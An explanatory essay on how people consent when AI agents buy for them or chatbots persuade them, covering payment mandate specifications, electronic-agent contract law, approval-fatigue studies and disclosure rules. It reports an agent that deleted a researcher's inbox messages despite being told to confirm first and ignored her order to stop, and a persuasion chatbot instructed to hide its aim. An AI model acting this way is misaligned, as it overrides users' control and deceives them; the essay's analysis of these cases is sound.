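When Ruth gives a general permission, she authorises a result without knowing what it might involve. Limits protect her only against dangers she has thought of. She thought of the price, but to ask for a refundable package that left her healthy teeth alone, she would already have needed to know most of what matters about these packages. Limits work better for things people buy repeatedly, such as printer paper, because the buyers know what can go wrong.

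Ruth has the most control if she approves the final act, but the agent may already have chosen among the options by then. In the user study *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), an agent called Operator asked for confirmation before placing an order, but chose among several valid products without consulting anyone. One participant wanted to see the top three choices first. If Ruth sees only one package, she can't tell that another clinic would have kept her healthy teeth.

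A limit that a person sets also has to restrict what the agent actually does. Yan (2026) recounts in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

### How payment schemes record a yes

A clinic that receives an order from software can't easily tell whether a person wanted it. Payment and technology companies have therefore begun to specify signed records of what the user approved. One of these schemes is Google's AP2, whose specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol*, describes one procedure for when the user is present and another for when she isn't.

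If Ruth is present, the purchase goes like this:

1. Her agent assembles the order, and the clinic returns a signed copy.
2. The agent passes the order to a "Trusted Surface", a screen that ordinary code must run without any language model.
3. Ruth sees the order, proves who she is, for example with her fingerprint, and approves.
4. The screen produces two signed records called mandates, one for what she is buying and one for the payment. A code computed from the order ties both to it, so nobody can later substitute a different one.
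5. The clinic and the payment companies check the mandates, take the money and return signed receipts.

If Ruth will be absent, she first approves "open" mandates, which contain limits instead of an order. The agent finds a package and signs the final mandates with its own key, and the clinic checks that they fall within her limits. According to AP2's *Flow Examples*, a seller that can't check a limit can return an error so that the user returns to approve the actual order. Open mandates should also expire as soon as the task allows, and the sample in AP2's *Agent Authorization* lasts an hour.

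Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft specification for similar records, lets an absent user's permission last between 24 hours and 30 days. Software enforces limits on the amount, the payee and the merchant, but not descriptions such as a product's name or size, which are only informational. Ruth's $12,000 limit would therefore be enforced, while a note about her healthy teeth might have no effect. AP2 lets companies define new kinds of limit, and a seller's system must treat any limit it doesn't recognise as failed. If someone created a "refundable only" limit, it could therefore block the sale or return the decision to Ruth.

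OpenAI has taken a more cautious approach to purchases through ChatGPT. Under its *Agentic Checkout Spec*, the order goes through when the customer clicks "Buy". The sample permission in a companion document, Agentic Commerce's *Delegate payment*, covers one purchase from one merchant, up to a maximum amount and until a set time.

These records are good evidence that Ruth, or someone who could unlock her phone, approved what was on the screen, but much weaker evidence that she understood it. AP2's sample screen shows the item's name, quantity and price (one adult Holland Lop rabbit, $150), but doesn't mention refunds or how long rabbits live. The equivalent for Ruth would be "Lower implant package, 1, $11,400". The specification calls for "informed user consent", but none of its steps checks what the user has understood.

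In one version of AP2, the company that provides the agent also runs the approval screen and signs on the user's behalf. So if Ruth complained about the agent, the record of her approval would come from the company she was complaining about. Both specifications leave it to others to handle disputes. These design choices may spread, because the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in, is basing shared specifications on both.

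### Contracts that nobody reviewed

American law had rules for purchases like Ruth's long before people shopped with language models. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law that nearly every state has enacted. It defines an electronic agent as a program used to start or respond to an action without an individual reviewing it. Under section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody knew what the agents were doing or saw the terms. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* adopts this rule almost word for word.

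The drafters explained that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. They regarded an electronic agent as a tool, so its acts count as the acts of the person who uses it. Their examples were a bookseller's website and a carmaker's computer that reorders parts. They also foresaw programs that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

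Ruth therefore can't escape the contract just because she never saw the package. But section 14 leaves the rest of contract law in place, so she could still argue that the clinic misled her or that the agent went beyond her instructions. The second argument may be harder to make about software than about a person. When a human agent exceeds their authority, the buyer is usually bound only if she gave the seller reason to think the agent was authorized. If courts treat software purely as a tool, they may put more of the risk of unauthorized purchases on its user.

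If the clinic had received a signed mandate capped at $12,000 and charged Ruth $13,000, it could hardly claim to have thought she agreed. But the mandate would not help her with a charge of $11,400, which is within the limit, and she did ask for an implant package.

The Act also leaves the legal effect of a signature to other law. If the agent had signed the clinic's treatment form, the signature might count as Ruth's, but it wouldn't show that she had given informed consent to losing her teeth.

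### The right to undo an error

Section 10 of the Act lets an individual undo certain mistakes, and a seller can't remove this right in its terms. Ruth would have to meet all of these conditions:

- She made the error herself while dealing with the other side's electronic agent.
- That system gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct it.
- Once she learned of the error, she promptly told the other side about it and said that she hadn't intended to be bound.
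- She took reasonable steps to return whatever she had received.
- She hadn't used it or had any benefit from it.

The drafters were thinking of slips, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100. Their official comments suggest how the right would apply to different mistakes.

| What went wrong | Can Ruth use section 10? |
|---|---|
| She orders two packages instead of one on the clinic's website, which has no confirmation step | Yes, if she meets the other conditions |
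| She makes the same slip, but the website shows her the order and asks her to confirm it | No, because she had a chance to correct it |
| Her own agent books treatment for the wrong jaw | No, because the error wasn't hers; the general law of mistake applies |
| The clinic's chatbot persuades her that the package is best, and she accepts | Almost certainly not |

In the last case, Ruth pressed the button she meant to press. To use the right, she would have to tell the clinic that she hadn't intended to be bound, but she had, because the chatbot had persuaded her.

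Even if a court stretched "error" to cover a choice she now regrets, a confirmation screen would defeat her claim. A treatment plan that the clinic had emailed her might defeat it too, because the drafters thought that access to information alone could count as a benefit. She would have to rely on misrepresentation or undue influence instead, and both are harder to prove than a typing mistake.

A confirmation screen therefore protects the seller from this right even if the buyer doesn't read it, although the screen then does less to protect the buyer.

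### Do people check before they approve?

The largest body of evidence comes from programming, where agents often ask for permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that users were careless.

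The same article describes a more worrying experiment. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care than Ruth would about her savings, and Anthropic was arguing for its automated check. Still, the drop in refusals suggests that asking people more often makes each approval less meaningful as consent.

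Yan studied 113 people who don't work in software as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks the participants had set. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

| How participants controlled the agent | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
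| Approving every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| Automated review, with prompts for doubtful actions | 10.0 | 54% |
| Their own standing rules: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 40% |

Standing rules resemble the permission within limits that Ruth gave, and they did worst, though the gap between them and automated review could be due to chance. Participants rarely used the rules to decide anything in advance, setting 114 of 140 to "ask". When the agent then asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% among people who reviewed every action individually. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules.

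Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already been careful, though the study didn't test this. Some approvals may also have been sensible, since a person can decide at the airport that she wants the lounge. But a court or a clinic couldn't tell a real change of mind from a reflexive approval.

These participants still blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did. One likely reason is that Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the amount or the recipient, while the testers had to recognise a dangerous computer command. Other studies found that people miss errors that look normal. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an agent on programming tasks and were often highly confident while overlooking hidden defects. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people who read an agent's record of its steps missed small errors with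 large effects. Someone reading a treatment plan could easily miss Ruth's two healthy teeth on page four.

Supervision does have some value. In 14 of 16 tasks in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, participants were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs when they supervised an agent, often because they stopped it as soon as it did something unexpected. But a prompt may not contain what they need to notice. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may be elsewhere, for example in an earlier step. The prompt "Pay $11,400?" is useless to Ruth if she never learned what the package includes.

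Anthropic now relies less on approval prompts. An automated check looks for and blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. The agent then tries to find a safer way or asks the user. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that the check would become the default in most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to critical computer systems themselves.

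An automated check could detect that Ruth's payment is non-refundable, but it couldn't determine whether she would accept losing two healthy teeth. Only she can say, so the agent has to ask her in a way she will take seriously. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software workers, recommends that the prompt show more clearly what an action's consequences are and whether it can be undone. When the agent asks may matter too. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may reject a plan to improve it, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but users do seem to engage more with a plan than with a single step. Ruth would probably learn more from one comparison of three packages than from twenty requests to open a web page.

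### What the conversation can prove

Suppose Ruth later disputes the payment, and the clinic obtains her conversation with the agent. The decision itself is often missing from such conversations, even if they look like a complete record of it.

*Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (Tannenbaum, 2026) examined 317 real conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found 67 in which someone wanted help with a purchase, mostly of accommodation or travel. The AI suggested options or places to buy in 52 of them. The user wrote more about the purchase in only 18 conversations, and none of these users reported buying anything, committing to buy it or giving up the idea. One rejected some hotels as too expensive and too far away, but that doesn't show that they had given up on the trip.

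Nobody knows how many of the 67 people went on to buy something. Tannenbaum, whose company helps brands become more visible in AI answers, used a single AI to label the conversations, and no human independently checked the labels. But a few wrong labels would hardly change the main finding, that the decision is usually missing from the conversation.

Surveys can't fill this gap either. Tannenbaum cites one in which 57.5% of Americans who use AI at least occasionally said they had bought something because of a chatbot's recommendation. That could be true even if shopping conversations with chatbots rarely lead to a purchase. If each conversation had an independent 4% chance of leading to one, someone who had 20 conversations would have a 56% chance (1 − 0.96²⁰) of buying something at least once.

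When an agent buys something, its payment record supplies the missing outcome. Ruth's conversation would show what she asked for and what the agent told her, and the mandates would show what she approved and when. Together they could prove that the agent never mentioned the healthy teeth or that it exceeded her budget, but not that its recommendation caused her to buy, because she might have chosen the same clinic after talking to her sister. A message that mentioned the extractions wouldn't prove that she had read it, either. If Ruth had written before the payment, "So I lose all six teeth, even the two good ones, and I can't get my money back", that would be much better evidence of her consent than her fingerprint.

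## Should an AI persuader owe more disclosure than a human one?

If one of the four clinics had paid for her agent's recommendation, Ruth would have wanted to know before the agent spent her $11,400. She would want to know the same about a human broker. It is less obvious that an AI should have to disclose more than a human persuader does.

Suppose Graham, a 58-year-old warehouse manager in Leeds, has a guaranteed pension from a former employer. From age 65 it will pay him £12,000 a year for life, rising with prices, and if his wife outlives him she will get half of that. He can swap it for a lump sum of £240,000. An investment firm's chatbot urges him to take the lump sum and invest it with the firm, which charges 1.5% a year. He must see a regulated adviser before he transfers, but the chatbot may have convinced him by then.

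### The case for equal duties

If a salesman and a chatbot would influence Graham equally, regulating the chatbot more strictly seems arbitrary. Hackenburg and colleagues found some support for this, since an AI limited to human length and speed did no better than coached debaters. But the firm has no reason to limit its chatbot that way. The unrestricted AI's lead over humans was larger among people who knew little about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4), and few savers know much about pension transfers.

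Opponents of extra duties also point out that people don't read warnings, which is part of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's case against mandated disclosure. People can also read a disclosure and learn nothing from it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with an AI that argued for one of 60 policies. All of them knew that a campaign promoting the policy was behind the chat. Some received no other disclosure, some also saw the EU's label for AI-generated content, and the rest saw both the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which were to persuade them with facts and evidence and to hide that aim.

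Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no disclosure, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the label and instructions. Of those who saw only the label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards. The label made no difference, probably because at least 98% of every group, including the one without a label, knew they had been talking to an AI. The instructions contained new information and halved the effect. That reduction might not last if every website showed such a card, and the experiment measured opinions about policies, not pension decisions. Still, it suggests that people will use a short warning if it contains something they didn't know.

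Warnings may also put people off good advice. Participants who saw the instructions rated the chatbot about 5 points colder out of 100 than those who saw only the label, and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. They didn't cut the conversation short, but everyone had to complete two rounds, so we can't tell how many would have refused to start. Some of the 60 policies were presumably good ideas, and the disclosure weakened the arguments for those too. If Graham were seriously ill, a transfer might suit him, and a warning could make him miss it. The problem is limited because the duty would apply only to persuaders. Graham could instead consult an AI adviser that nobody had told to promote transfers, which would have no such instructions to disclose.

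Requiring disclosure also raises a constitutional objection in the United States, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached the charities. The judges thought the state could still make fundraisers disclose that they were professionals, or publish the figures itself.

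Advertisers have less protection than fundraisers. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can require them to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their terms, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not too burdensome. A requirement to disclose a plain fact can still fail this test. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made unlicensed pregnancy centres say they had no licence, in as many as 13 languages, because the state had shown only a hypothetical need for the notice.

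An American court would probably uphold a rule requiring the firm to tell Graham that a transfer is permanent. It would be more likely to strike down a rule requiring the firm to argue against its own product, because the firm could dispute the argument. These limits on compulsory disclosure protect human and AI persuaders alike, unless judges decide that a chatbot's output isn't speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a 14-year-old's suicide, a federal judge said in 2025 that she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

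### The case for higher duties

A salesman can mislead only a limited number of people in a week, but a firm can use one chatbot on a hundred thousand savers at once. That scale matters a great deal to a regulator, but it doesn't make Graham's own consent any worse, because a false claim would mislead him just as much if he were the only customer. Scale is therefore a better reason to inspect chatbots than to give Graham more disclosures. Chatbots are also easier to inspect, since a regulator can test one chatbot a thousand times but can't sit in on a thousand salesmen's calls.

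The volume of claims is a stronger reason for an AI to disclose more. The unrestricted AI in Hackenburg's experiment made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and Graham would need more than an hour to check them at two minutes each. It made about 25 more claims than the restricted AI and shifted opinions by 4.2 points more, or about 0.17 points per claim. At that rate, the 1.6 extra claims that debaters made per conversation after coaching would have gained them only a quarter of a point, which is too little to detect. The debaters made 54% more claims without becoming significantly more persuasive, but this is therefore only weak evidence that volume doesn't matter. None of the usual disclosures would help Graham check 37 claims, though a limit on the length of replies might.

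Some worry that an AI can tailor its arguments to what it knows about a person, but the evidence that tailoring makes them more persuasive is mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 out-argued human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponents, but also large studies in which tailoring added little to a strong generic message. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more for charity than generic ones in one of two studies, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worst in both. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) identified only one study that explicitly tested personalisation.

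Personal framing did make a large difference when people ranked shares with an AI's help. Perhaps tailoring matters more for investments because the right choice depends on the investor, whereas an argument for a policy is much the same for everyone. But a good adviser needs to know about Graham's health, debts and marriage. A rule that kept this information from the chatbot could make its advice worse, so it would be better to restrict how the firm uses the information.

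Human professionals also have a licence to lose, though many other human persuaders, such as door-to-door encyclopedia salesmen, never had one. KevinMD's *AI clinical judgment is what AI chatbots still lack* (2026), a doctor's opinion piece, contrasts physicians, whose authority can be revoked, with an AI health service whose terms disclaim responsibility and waive class actions. This is a fair complaint about many general-purpose chatbots, but Graham's firm needs the FCA's permission to advise on pension transfers whether it uses a person or a program, and the FCA can withdraw that permission.

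The best argument for a higher duty of disclosure is that a chatbot's instructions are hidden. Graham expects a salesman to sell, but a chatbot that promotes transfers can look exactly like one that only answers questions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants already knew that a campaign was behind the chat, and seeing the chatbot's instructions still halved its effect. Some may have reacted mainly to the order to hide the aim, which the experiment can't separate from the rest of the disclosure. A salesman who poses as an independent adviser is equally misleading, but a sales manager's informal hints leave no record, while the firm can publish a chatbot's instructions at almost no cost. That seems enough to justify requiring more disclosure of a chatbot's instructions than of a salesman's.

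### Six things the chatbot could disclose

| Disclosure | What Graham might read | Could it change his decision? |
|---|---|---|
| That it is an AI | "You are chatting with an AI system." | Very unlikely |
| Who pays | "We earn about £3,600 in the first year if you transfer, and nothing if you don't." | Possibly |
| What the firm told it to promote | "We instructed this chatbot to encourage transfers." | Possibly |
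| The best case against | "Your pension can't run out. The lump sum could, when you are about 85." | Yes |
| What he can't undo, and from when | "Once your scheme has paid out the money, it doesn't have to take you back." | Yes |
| Error or persuasion rates | "Reviewers judged 30 of our last 100 transfers unsuitable." | Yes, if the figures exist |

The payment matters more for what it costs Graham than as a sign of bias. Suppose his investments grow 1.5% a year faster than prices, and he draws £12,000 a year in today's money from age 65. Ignoring tax, the lump sum would last until he was about 92 without charges, but only until 85 with the firm's 1.5% charge. A charge is also easier to allow for than a bias, because Graham can subtract it.

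If firms had to publish their instructions, many would write blander ones, such as "help customers explore their options". A chatbot might also learn to push transfers without being instructed to, because the firm rewarded it for them during training. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures of this kind to be binding and open to audit, since otherwise everyone must rely on what the company reports. An audit would need to cover the training rewards as well as the instructions.

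The case against the transfer would give Graham facts that the chatbot may have left out, such as his wife's £6,000 a year. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a medical review, warns that an accurate but unbalanced answer can compromise a patient's autonomy. The regulator or the pension scheme should write the case against the transfer, because the firm has an incentive to write a weak one. Graham should read it after his last conversation with the chatbot, which could otherwise rebut it at length.

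The warning about permanence is short, and he can accept it without doubting anything else the chatbot told him. He may easily mistake his thirty-day right to cancel the new contract for a right to get his old pension back, and the warning could correct that. If he knows that the decision becomes final when the scheme pays out, he knows he has to finish checking before then.

Error rates are harder to use, because an average would be a poor guide to the answer Graham received. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026), from the AAFP, an American family doctors' organisation, reports that slight changes in the wording of questions often led to dramatically different advice. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, describes a chatbot that told one user to lie down in a dark room and correctly sent another to emergency care.

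A firm that published its chatbot's persuasion rate would have to measure customers' behaviour rather than their attitudes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) report two experiments with 14,779 people, in which an AI tried to persuade some participants to sign real petitions or give money to charity. They found no correlation between how much an AI changed attitudes and how much it changed behaviour.

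Counting transfers would not be enough either. Suppose 12 in 100 savers transfer after using the chatbot, compared with 5 in 100 who read a neutral guide. The chatbot is then responsible for 7 of the 12 transfers, but those 7 people may be better or worse off. Graham would learn much more from the share of transfers that were unsuitable, but in the British Steel case nobody counted those until years later, and a new chatbot would have no record.

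The disclosures most likely to change Graham's decision are about the transfer, so he needs them just as much from a salesman.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Current laws on AI disclosure mostly require companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, which is the disclosure that would help Graham least. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required this of companies that supply chatbots since 2 August 2026, unless it is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the exception narrowly, and don't accept a notice that appears only in the terms and conditions. One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects that chatbots giving financial or health advice will probably have to repeat it. Under the guidelines, AI agents should also disclose whom they are acting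 for. The guidelines are not binding, but companies that break Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for small companies).

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be told they are dealing with a chatbot, but not who pays for it or what its instructions are. The duty also doesn't apply if a salesman properly reviews an AI's messages and sends them himself, though they might influence a customer just as much. The EU's older Unfair Commercial Practices Directive fills part of the gap. Failing to reveal a commercial purpose that isn't apparent from the context can count as misleading customers, whether a business uses a person or a program. If a chatbot manipulates people into significant harm, a separate ban in the AI Act may apply.

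Other parts of the AI Act start later because of the AI Omnibus, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026. Companies whose generative AI was on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to its output, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* gives 2 February 2027 as the date for making watermark detection work across systems. The main rules for high-risk AI, originally due in August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains.

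California's 2018 bot law is narrower than Article 50. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025), it bans using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of its messages and so promote a sale or influence a vote. A company that discloses the bot isn't liable under this law, whatever the bot is promoting. The bill AB 410 would originally have required every bot to identify itself before any interaction. It passed the Assembly by 77 votes to 2, but a committee held it back in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

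In September 2026, California added customer service rules for businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) forbids them to present a customer service chatbot as human, and requires a clear disclosure if a reasonable person would probably be misled. When customers ask for a human, the business must also try in good faith to connect them within 15 minutes or give them an appointment within one business day. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law, which should take effect on January 1, 2027, exempts hospitals' communications about care, so a hospital's chatbot could promote an operation to Helen without being covered.

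### When a chatbot advises patients directly

These laws don't settle who pays if a chatbot's advice harms someone. Etkin and Joralemon (2026) examine this question for chatbots that advise patients about prescription drugs in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*. In their example, ChatGPT reported no interaction between Paxlovid, a Covid treatment, and verapamil, a heart drug, although the combination can cause dangerously low blood pressure. That test dates from 2024, and newer models probably do better. But in a survey of 2,406 US adults that year, 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those users, or about 7% of everyone surveyed, had changed their medication because of it.

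Under the learned intermediary doctrine in American law, a drug company normally meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the prescribing doctor, who must then inform the patient. Etkin and Joralemon think the doctrine may also protect the developer of an AI that advises doctors. They argue that the developer loses this protection if a chatbot advises patients directly, because there is no doctor in between. Courts haven't settled whether product liability, negligence or some other theory applies instead.

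*Garcia* suggests that disclaimers may not protect developers. The judge accepted that a chatbot can count as a product in a claim for defective design, despite the disclaimers in its terms of service. But the case settled in January 2026 before any appeal court reviewed the ruling, and it did not concern prescribing advice. *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions*, a study of answers about a hormonal disorder, also warns that a disclaimer alone doesn't determine who is responsible. It adds that patients may reasonably think a hospital endorses the chatbot on its website.

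Etkin and Joralemon are more immediately concerned with doctors. They argue that under ordinary malpractice law, doctors may have to ask whether patients have used a chatbot for advice about their medicines or symptoms. American doctors already have to ask what their patients are taking, but that question can miss a drug that a patient has stopped, or is thinking of starting, because of a chatbot. Patients mention herbal and similar remedies only about a third of the time, often because nobody asks. Asking about chatbots would take a few seconds, and Helen's surgeon could have learned about her three evenings that way. But it would be unfair if developers could then blame a busy surgeon for failing to correct what their chatbots had told a patient.

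### Duties to act in the customer's interest

Disclosure leaves Graham to protect himself, but suitability rules restrict what an adviser can recommend to him. Under the FCA's rules, a pension transfer adviser must learn about Graham's finances and aims, and start from the assumption that a transfer won't suit him. In the United States, Regulation Best Interest has required brokers since 2020 to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, without putting their own interests first. It also bans contests and quotas based on sales of particular securities within a limited period. If a firm rewarded its chatbot for this month's sales of one fund, that would be very similar.

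These duties can protect people who don't read disclosures, but only if they are enforced. Suitability rules already existed when advisers failed the steelworkers. The rules also apply only to regulated firms and recommendations, so they may not cover a general-purpose chatbot or one that claims to give only information.

In 2023, the SEC, the main US securities regulator, proposed that brokers and investment advisers using AI or predictive analytics with investors be required to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest that put the firm ahead of the investor. The SEC doubted that disclosure would be enough. Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025) describes the aim as stopping firms from using the technology to influence investors in ways that benefited the firm and harmed the investors. Critics complained that the proposal defined technology so broadly that it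 could cover a spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew the proposal in *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) and said that any future rule would need a new proposal. Brokers' existing duties still apply when they use AI to make recommendations.

Jack Balkin, a constitutional law professor at Yale, has proposed a duty of loyalty that would extend beyond finance. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), he pointed out that doctors and lawyers learn their clients' secrets and do work their clients can't easily check, so the law forbids them to use what they know against their clients. Balkin argued that online companies in a similar position should have similar, though narrower, duties. The idea suits chatbots even better than the social networks and search engines of 2016. If Graham told a chatbot that he was afraid of dying young like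 his father, this duty would forbid the chatbot's owner to use that fear to sell him a transfer.

Lina Khan and David Pozen opposed the proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), arguing that a company whose profits depend on influencing its users can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. A doctor may occasionally have a conflict of interest, but an advertising company's conflict is built into how it makes money. They also feared that a vague duty of loyalty would make such companies look trustworthy and weaken support for stronger reforms. Balkin replied that directors' duties to shareholders have never allowed them to break the law, so a statutory duty to users would come first.

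That answers the legal objection but not the commercial one. A company that charges subscriptions could be loyal to Graham without losing income, because it earns the same whatever he does with his pension. His investment firm earns nothing unless he transfers it. A duty of loyalty therefore suits an AI adviser, but an AI could hardly meet that duty and still act as a persuader.

### Banning paid promotion of irreversible options

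Lawmakers could go further and ban payment for promoting irreversible options. Graham's firm could still explain transfers if he asked, but neither a salesman nor a software company could earn more by talking him into one. Britain has already banned contingent fees for most pension transfer advice and, since 2019, most cold calls about pensions. The cold-call ban wouldn't help Graham if he opened the chatbot himself. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot shifted opinions by 6.3 points even after participants had read its instructions. A ban on payment would remove much of the motive for building such a chatbot.

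But the ban would be far too broad if it applied to every irreversible choice. Nobody can undo a vaccination or the removal of a tumour, and health services have good reason to pay for campaigns that promote both. Refusing treatment can be just as final, so a ban that covered only treatments would leave people free to profit from promoting refusal. A ban on commissions also wouldn't remove a clinic's own interest, because the clinic earns money from each operation. In the United States, a ban on truthful advertising would have to satisfy the test in *Central Hudson* (1980), which requires the government to show that the restriction directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. That would be difficult if a good disclosure could serve the same interest equally well.

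A narrower ban seems more promising. It could list transactions, such as giving up a guaranteed pension or having cosmetic surgery, and prohibit any payment or training reward that depends on the customer saying yes. Inspectors could check compliance from contracts and training records without deciding what counts as manipulation. The FCA didn't measure whether its ban on contingent fees had stopped the right pension transfers, but a similar check should be easier for chatbots if firms must record every conversation.
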